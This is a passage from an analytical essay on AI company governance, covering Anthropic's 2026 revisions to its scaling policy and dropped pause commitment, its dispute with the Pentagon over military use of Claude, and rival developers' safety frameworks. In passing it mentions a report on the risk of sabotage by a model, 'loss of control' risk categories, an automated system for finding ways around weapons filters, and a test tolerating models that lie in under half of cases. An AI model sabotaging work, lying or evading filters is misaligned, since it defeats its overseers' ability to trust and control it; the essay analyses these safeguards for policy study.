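Anthropic also made a less noticed change to its threshold for automated research. Version 2.2 required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. However, a company close to a threshold has a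 reason to move it even if it has no competitors.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields such as weapons or AI.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

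If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection. Here too, it must delay until it can do so.

The last commitment, which Anthropic calls general upleveling, applies when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay anything.

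Suppose three rivals, A, B and C, are each a few months away from a highly capable model. A and B have made strong safety arguments that outside experts accept, and C has published nothing. Anthropic doesn't have to match A and B, because it lacks strong evidence about C. The commitment for a leader doesn't apply either, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead. If A has a cheap and effective new safeguard, Anthropic must try to adopt it, but it can release its own model in the meantime. C's silence is enough to remove both duties to delay, even if C is the smallest of the four companies. If C were several years behind, it wouldn't count, and Anthropic would have to match A and B.

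This condition is harder to meet when more rivals are near the frontier. If each of three rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all three did so would be 51 per cent. With five rivals, it would be 33 per cent. These odds would be better if rivals copied each other's practices.

The same situations would have had different results under the second version of the policy:

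| Situation | Second version | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all have strong safeguards | Anthropic meets its own requirements or pauses | It matches its rivals or delays |
| C is known to lack them and poses a serious risk | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and press for regulation | It has no duty to delay |
| Nobody outside C knows | It probably has to meet its own requirements or pause | It has no duty to delay |
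| No rival is close | It meets its own requirements or pauses | It makes a strong safety argument or delays while its lead lasts |

The third row shows the largest difference. Anthropic formerly needed a reason to relax its safeguards, but now it does not have to tighten them without evidence. Since developers know little about each other's unreleased models and internal security, the result will often depend on which side has to produce the evidence.

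If A, B and C adopted the same appendix, each of the four companies would have to be careful only once it had strong evidence about the other three. None would have to go first, so until then all four could hurry without breaking their commitments. This resembles the earlier race example, in which each of the two labs did best by copying the other.

### The policy after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A doesn't require it. This answers readers who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it doesn't oblige the company to pause.

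The revisions also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. Since late April, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers.

The definition of "highly capable" also changed, which affects when Appendix A applies. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

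Under this second test, AI could be doing much of the research without triggering either duty to delay. If AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, the pace would not have doubled. Anthropic decided in July that this case should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. The company also acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define.

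### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause may not reduce the danger to society, because that danger depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stopped and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

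The argument depends on how a pause would affect everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's own models add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and that losing its safety research during a pause would add 1.5 points. A pause that nobody followed would raise the risk by half a point. But the pause would be worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5 per cent chance of leading to rules that cut the risk by 20 points. Two people who agree that one company can't solve the problem alone could therefore still disagree about pausing if one put that chance at 1 per cent and the other at 5.

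Anthropic gave three further reasons. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade a government or a competitor to act.

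Another was the political climate. The US federal government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of AI safety, so the help Anthropic had counted on in 2023 had not arrived.

The third was that no company can reach some security levels on its own. RAND's fifth level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. RAND said that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

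Only some of these reasons depend on competition. Ambiguous tests would trouble even a developer that had no rivals. Unreachable security is a reason to drop the promise only if waiting means falling behind, since a developer without rivals could wait until the security existed.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it at much greater length. He helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and says a voluntary pause was never one of its main purposes. He wanted companies to speed up their safety work, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

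In his experience, a commitment works well when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 rules led many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making its models hard to misuse for weapons, and he doubts that they would have managed it otherwise. The undefined higher levels instead gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the next threshold, because the company might have to stop for years if it had. Williams and Freund also mention this problem, which could make the published account of the risk too reassuring.

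Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone. He doesn't think anyone can give a good definition of them in advance, because they depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence others would find convincing. In the climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to encourage its rivals, probably making it easier for them to raise money and recruit. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

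Anthropic wrote in the policy itself that a collective action problem drove the change. Karnofsky says the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that he began pressing for it in February 2025. Both explanations could be true, but competitors play a smaller part in Karnofsky's.

### The dispute over broken promises

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced public criticism and perhaps regulators for such a release. A Risk Report that admits the danger and defends the release will cause less alarm. They also think a real pause could have prompted others to act, a possibility Karnofsky considers remote. But their concern is limited because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

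They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused when necessary, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to play down its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer. Anthropic could also have left the promise in place until a model made a decision necessary, in case technology or politics improved first. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong. Mowshowitz thinks it is better to announce such a change early than on the day the company needs it.

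But Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He argues that the escape clause in the second version seemed meant for emergencies, while Anthropic now holds back only if all its important competitors do. He compares this with an earlier episode, in which many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capability. It later did, and they then heard that it had never promised not to. He would now describe Anthropic's plans as intentions and reserve the word "commitment" for something the company can't easily revise.

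The most serious complaint is about how Anthropic's employees described the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

When someone complained that the first version of the commitment did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. He has since said he was explaining what the conditions were, not claiming they would never change. Mowshowitz answers that if Anthropic did not break a commitment, it had been using the word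 "commitment" in a highly misleading way.

Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thinks critics take Hubinger's reply out of context. But he considers version 3.0 an improvement, because precise thresholds set years in advance had distorted the company's priorities. His colleague Sam Bowman admits that Anthropic misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but argues that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can check more of them.

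The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given its aims. According to Mowshowitz, almost nobody wanted the company to pause merely because it had promised to. The critics want it to face consequences for having made the promise, so that companies think harder before making another. That seems reasonable, since a developer's promise is useful to its rivals, its staff and governments only if the developer would suffer for breaking it.

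### The delay of November 2026

By the autumn, Anthropic was arguing for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the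 filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model.

Anthropic therefore paused some work on its own, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. This weakens the view that it dropped the promise because it would never accept a delay. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. Amodei called the delays costly, but six weeks is short compared with the years Karnofsky thought the old rules might require.

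Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, while Anthropic would try 14 days itself. Anthropic's own wait would be roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it recommends for everyone. Version 3.0 likewise separates the company's plans from its recommendations. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the 14 days wholly inadequate and compared the offer to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

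The Roadmap has produced more modest results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal partly because it expected to achieve it, so meeting such goals can't show what the company would do if safety required a long and expensive delay.

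### Whether supporters or rivals caused the change

Anthropic's leaders and board made this decision, and there is no sign that supporters forced them to. The company also looked able to win. Its share of enterprise spending on model APIs had overtaken OpenAI's by late 2025 and was still rising, and Mowshowitz described it as arguably in the lead when he wrote about version 3.0.

Anthropic could still have acted on losses it expected, as the Populists did in 1896. The best evidence for this is Karnofsky's remark about fundraising and recruiting. Investors and engineers who left a paused lab because it no longer seemed likely to lead would be deserting it as voters desert a party that seems unlikely to win. But in his account, the main fear is that rivals would carry on, and the money and staff they would gain are a further consequence.

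The November delay was a small test of how investors, one group of Anthropic's supporters, react. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors who thought slowing down would make the company lose should have sold. But one morning's price is weak evidence, especially since rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend. Investors might also react differently to a year-long pause.

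The stated reasons fit the race models better. Anthropic reasons much like the safety-focused lab in the earlier race example, but adds that a lab loses its influence on safety if it falls behind. This argument doesn't require a single prize, but it does require the loss of influence to be large. Amodei writes that Anthropic can encourage good practices at other companies without being the leader, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race so hard. If second or third place still brings considerable influence, a pause would reduce Anthropic's influence much less than Kaplan suggested when he said that the company would most likely lose relevance.

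Competition doesn't explain everything in version 3.0. Ambiguous tests would be a problem even if Anthropic had no rivals. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. Board approval would hardly have slowed the company down, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving it out. Karnofsky's general reluctance to make rigid commitments is a more likely reason.

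The escape clause makes the concession smaller than many headlines implied, because the duty to pause had depended on competitors since 2024. Yet Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen, and it did not say that a competitor had triggered the clause, so it seems to have given up the promise before any rival's behaviour released it. It also shifted the future burden of evidence in its own favour. Anthropic lost a distinctive position, but it moved only part of the way towards the rest of the industry. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that gave the kind of structured explanation for its decisions to proceed that Risk Reports require.

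If rivals were the main cause, Anthropic should return to stricter limits once rules bind all the leading developers. Amodei's proposals for legislation are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, which is also consistent with it. The explanation would look much weaker if Anthropic lobbied to loosen a binding limit that Congress had taken up.

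## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new policy dropping its pause commitment took effect, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two other limits. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth controlled all of the Pentagon's business, and other developers were ready to take Anthropic's place, so his decision looks more like a single-seat election than anything in the open market does.

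### From contract to ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains a detailed history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things that its ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited the two disputed uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivery, so it had to trust the Pentagon to respect the contract.

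In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the February meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic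 to provide Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

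At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told all military contractors, suppliers and partners to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reports that late that night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified network.

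Negotiations with Anthropic continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the main memo supporting the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Elected leaders and their commanders, unlike a company's executives, answer to the public for those operations. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed mostly about who would decide in future cases.

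Some of those cases could be hard. Suppose commanders wanted to use Claude in a system that fires at incoming aircraft faster than a person could approve each shot. The Pentagon might call this ordinary air defence, while Anthropic might call it lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception, which would be a serious constraint in combat. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operational decisions beyond its two usage limits.

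Amodei gave a different argument for each limit. He considered current models too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, but he did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. His objection to autonomous weapons could disappear as the technology improves.

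Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was partly moral, and it applied even where surveillance was legal. The US government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this. The Pentagon's argument seems strongest here, because Anthropic was asking a government department to accept a stricter rule than Congress had passed. But Anthropic was only refusing to sell its own product for that purpose, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Ending the contract would have removed any veto Anthropic had, so the Pentagon needed some other reason for the label.

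### The terms OpenAI accepted

Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to the same two principles for OpenAI, but the companies' statements show important differences in the details. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of its contract.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
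| Autonomous weapons | None that select and attack targets without people, until the models are reliable and proper guardrails exist | The AI may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws |
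| Enforcement | Contract terms, which Anthropic could not check | Contract terms, plus filters run by OpenAI, access only through the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on other rules, so if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, the clause alone would no longer forbid OpenAI's models from directing it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause about human control refers to policy in general.

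The surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract became stronger within days. It initially ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that covered commercially purchased data, the example Amodei had used four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. However, the new wording covers only intentional and deliberate surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

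OpenAI considers its agreement safer than Anthropic's original contract because it can check how the Pentagon uses its models. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would have to run a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't allow. That argument is convincing for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for a system in which a model on a distant server picks targets and sends them to weapons. OpenAI's filters and staff would matter more there. In a memo to employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Both companies have an interest in this comparison.

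OpenAI's filters could stop a military request during processing, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. If the Pentagon was worried about a supplier's practical power to interfere, it accepted more of that power from OpenAI than it had faced from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have cared more about establishing in writing that the government decides which lawful uses are acceptable. OpenAI gave the Pentagon that wording and asked it to offer the same terms to every developer. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not have received the label.

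The March wording moved OpenAI closer to Anthropic on surveillance. In Meguid's terms, OpenAI acted like a large party adopting part of a smaller party's policy. OpenAI said it made the change to clarify its principles, so it is uncertain how much Anthropic's refusal influenced it.

### Two courts reach different conclusions

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that fall under different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and their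 remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

The court also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off on Trump's order. But it confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. The California ruling therefore protected Anthropic from wider punishment but did not entitle it to military contracts.

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. They weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that distrust of the vendor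 and the unpredictability of AI, which Judge Neomi Rao called "a fundamental black box," could be sufficient grounds for the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with the same two judges in the majority. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the result a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk in its information systems, whether the department or its contractors used it there (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

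If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it can't order those contractors to stop using Claude in unrelated business, as Hegseth tried to do in February.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not decided and the two sides had announced no settlement.

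The outcome matters for other developers too. If a buyer can label a supplier a security risk as well as end its contract, the supplier risks much more than that contract by refusing the buyer's terms.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, was about $14 billion in February. Losing the agreement would have cost the company at most about 0.7 per cent of that.

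Anthropic estimated in court that the wider measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it needed to show serious harm to win its case, but the government submitted no evidence against these figures.

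Amodei had sounded much calmer when he addressed customers in March. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said the label did not affect the vast majority of them, because it covered Claude only when used as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two accounts are compatible because the estimate in court also covered Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's order to federal agencies, which went well beyond the formal label.

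Some customers reacted before either court had ruled. More than 100 companies told Anthropic they feared the consequences of working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence.

It is less clear how much government business Anthropic lost. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, but government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, which the court attributed to its own injunction. News reports from April, cited in the court's order, described NASA and the NSA as starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just called Anthropic a security threat.

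Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion by June, more than three times the February figure. The company kept growing during the dispute, but this doesn't show that the refusal was harmless or that it attracted customers. Demand for Anthropic's models was already rising fast, and the injunction prevented much of the threatened damage. Without the injunction, many more contractors might have had to drop Anthropic.

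### Exclusion by one buyer and desertion by many

Only one candidate can win a parliamentary seat, but the Pentagon could buy from several developers, and OpenAI wanted it to offer the same terms to all of them. OpenAI could therefore have won its agreement without Anthropic losing anything. Anthropic was like a party whose candidates must swear an oath before they can stand for election. Several parties may take the oath and win seats, but one that refuses gets none, however many people would have voted for it.

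The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was also not desertion of a company that looked unable to win. Hegseth admired Claude enough to consider forcing Anthropic to supply it, but he rejected the company's policy. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals judges identified Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the label.

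Military contractors come closer to deserting Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Suppose a contractor makes $50 million a year from Pentagon work, and using Claude for its civilian work is worth $1 million a year more than using the next-best model. Dropping Claude would make financial sense if keeping it raised the yearly chance of losing the Pentagon work by more than 2 percentage points.

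The contractor would then leave a supplier it prefers because of what it expects someone else to do, which resembles the psychological effect in elections. But the contractor is protecting its own income and doesn't need to believe that Anthropic will fall behind in AI. The partner that switched models for the Food and Drug Administration may have reasoned this way, but the court record doesn't show whether it still preferred Claude.

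Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. They did not have to choose between labs, because they could support Anthropic's position in court while still working for its rivals.

Before the ultimatum, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its military restrictions, which brought its terms closer to what the Pentagon wanted from every developer. But it kept the last two when the cost of keeping them rose from one contract to possibly billions of dollars. After Hegseth announced the label, Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position on either.

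Anthropic kept these two limits in the same week that it dropped its pause commitment. The race models would predict this, since only the pause would have slowed it down. But this is weak evidence for those models, because keeping the limits also put revenue at risk, and Anthropic's leaders may simply have felt more strongly about surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic's size also made it easier to refuse. Losing the Pentagon agreement alone would have cut a third of the revenue of a lab that made $300 million a year, and such a lab might not have been able to afford two lawsuits or wait months for a ruling. A single large buyer can therefore put the most pressure on small labs, even when it thinks their technology is the best available.

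## The spread of safety frameworks among larger developers

Few developers followed Anthropic's stand on military use, but many now have a safety framework like the one it published in September 2023. Some were far larger than Anthropic when they wrote their frameworks. In those cases the larger developers moved toward the smaller one, as large parties do when they take up a small party's issue. How far this eased the pressure on Anthropic depends on whether its rivals accepted the demanding parts of the idea as well as the easy ones.

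### From one policy to a dozen

OpenAI was second, publishing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (*An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, although Google DeepMind's came eight months later.

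Google DeepMind's framework came out days before an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level, which was a version of Anthropic's promise to pause.

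Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (the maker of Grok) waited until the last two weeks before the deadline, the Paris summit, to publish a first framework or a draft. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks by the end of that year.

### The race to the top

Anthropic had hoped for something like this spread of safety frameworks. It describes a "race to the top", in which developers have incentives to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. It expected frameworks to become a voluntary standard first and then influence legislation.

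Amodei explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A company adopts a good practice and gains some advantage from it, perhaps because people want to work there. Its rivals copy the practice to avoid looking worse. The first company then loses its advantage and has to find another way to lead, but the whole industry is safer. The argument also gives a safety-focused lab a reason to stay near the frontier, since a large developer is unlikely to worry about comparisons with a little-known lab.

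The word "advantage" is the weak point, because in the earlier race example a lab with a careful rival expected 5.96 from haste and 5.40 from care. A good example alone would not have persuaded it to be careful. Lost recruits, lost customers or trouble with officials would have to reduce the payoff from haste by more than 0.56. If both labs are already hasty, the reduction has to exceed 1.28 before either would change course alone. A reduction between those two figures would keep a careful industry careful but would not change a hasty one.

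A safety framework is easy to publish, so rivals will probably copy that first. Filters that block help with biological weapons are a greater burden, because they use computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate researchers. Anthropic reports that some other companies have built filters similar to its own. OpenAI, for example, switched on its stronger biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. The adoption of these safeguards is better evidence of a race to the top than the number of frameworks, though the timing may also reflect that both companies' models were approaching the same danger at about the same time.

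### What the frameworks require

The frameworks share a basic design: the developer names some dangerous capabilities, tests for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The versions published in 2025 differ a good deal in their details.

| Developer | Main risks covered | What triggers action | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A "High" or "Critical" capability | Add safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
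| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | A "critical capability level" in one of these areas | Tighten security and review the case for safety before release |
| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | A model that makes a specified catastrophe possible or much easier | Stop development in the worst case, or withhold the model until the risk falls |
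| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Scores on chosen tests | Keep the scores within set limits |

OpenAI's thresholds cover only severe harm, by which it means an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal advisory group recommends what to do about a dangerous model, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

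xAI's limits are the easiest to check because they are numbers. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about weapons, and should lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. Meta's rule is harder to apply. It asks whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so the answer depends partly on what people could already do with other tools.

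*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 revision, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The critic also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical capability. Until it did, the framework required it to halt further development of any model with such a capability. OpenAI had to interpret its own pause rule sooner than most people expected.

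### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic's rivals also wrote exceptions similar to the one Anthropic added to its policy in October 2024. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Two months later, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the overall danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future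 of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 90 when a rival at 40 releases a dangerous model. OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards 41 if it judged that this added little to the danger. A third company with the same clause could do the same, citing the same rival. If every framework contained the clause, the least careful developer would largely determine how careful the others had to be. Having to announce an adjustment does restrain a company, because employees and regulators then know when to object. But the company decides for itself whether the added risk is meaningful.

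Three leading developers adopted such exceptions within about six months. They may have copied each other, or each may have separately wanted to avoid being the only one bound by its promises. Race models predict the second, even if OpenAI had not read Anthropic's policy. Either way, the frameworks became more alike partly because the companies loosened them.

### Independent grades

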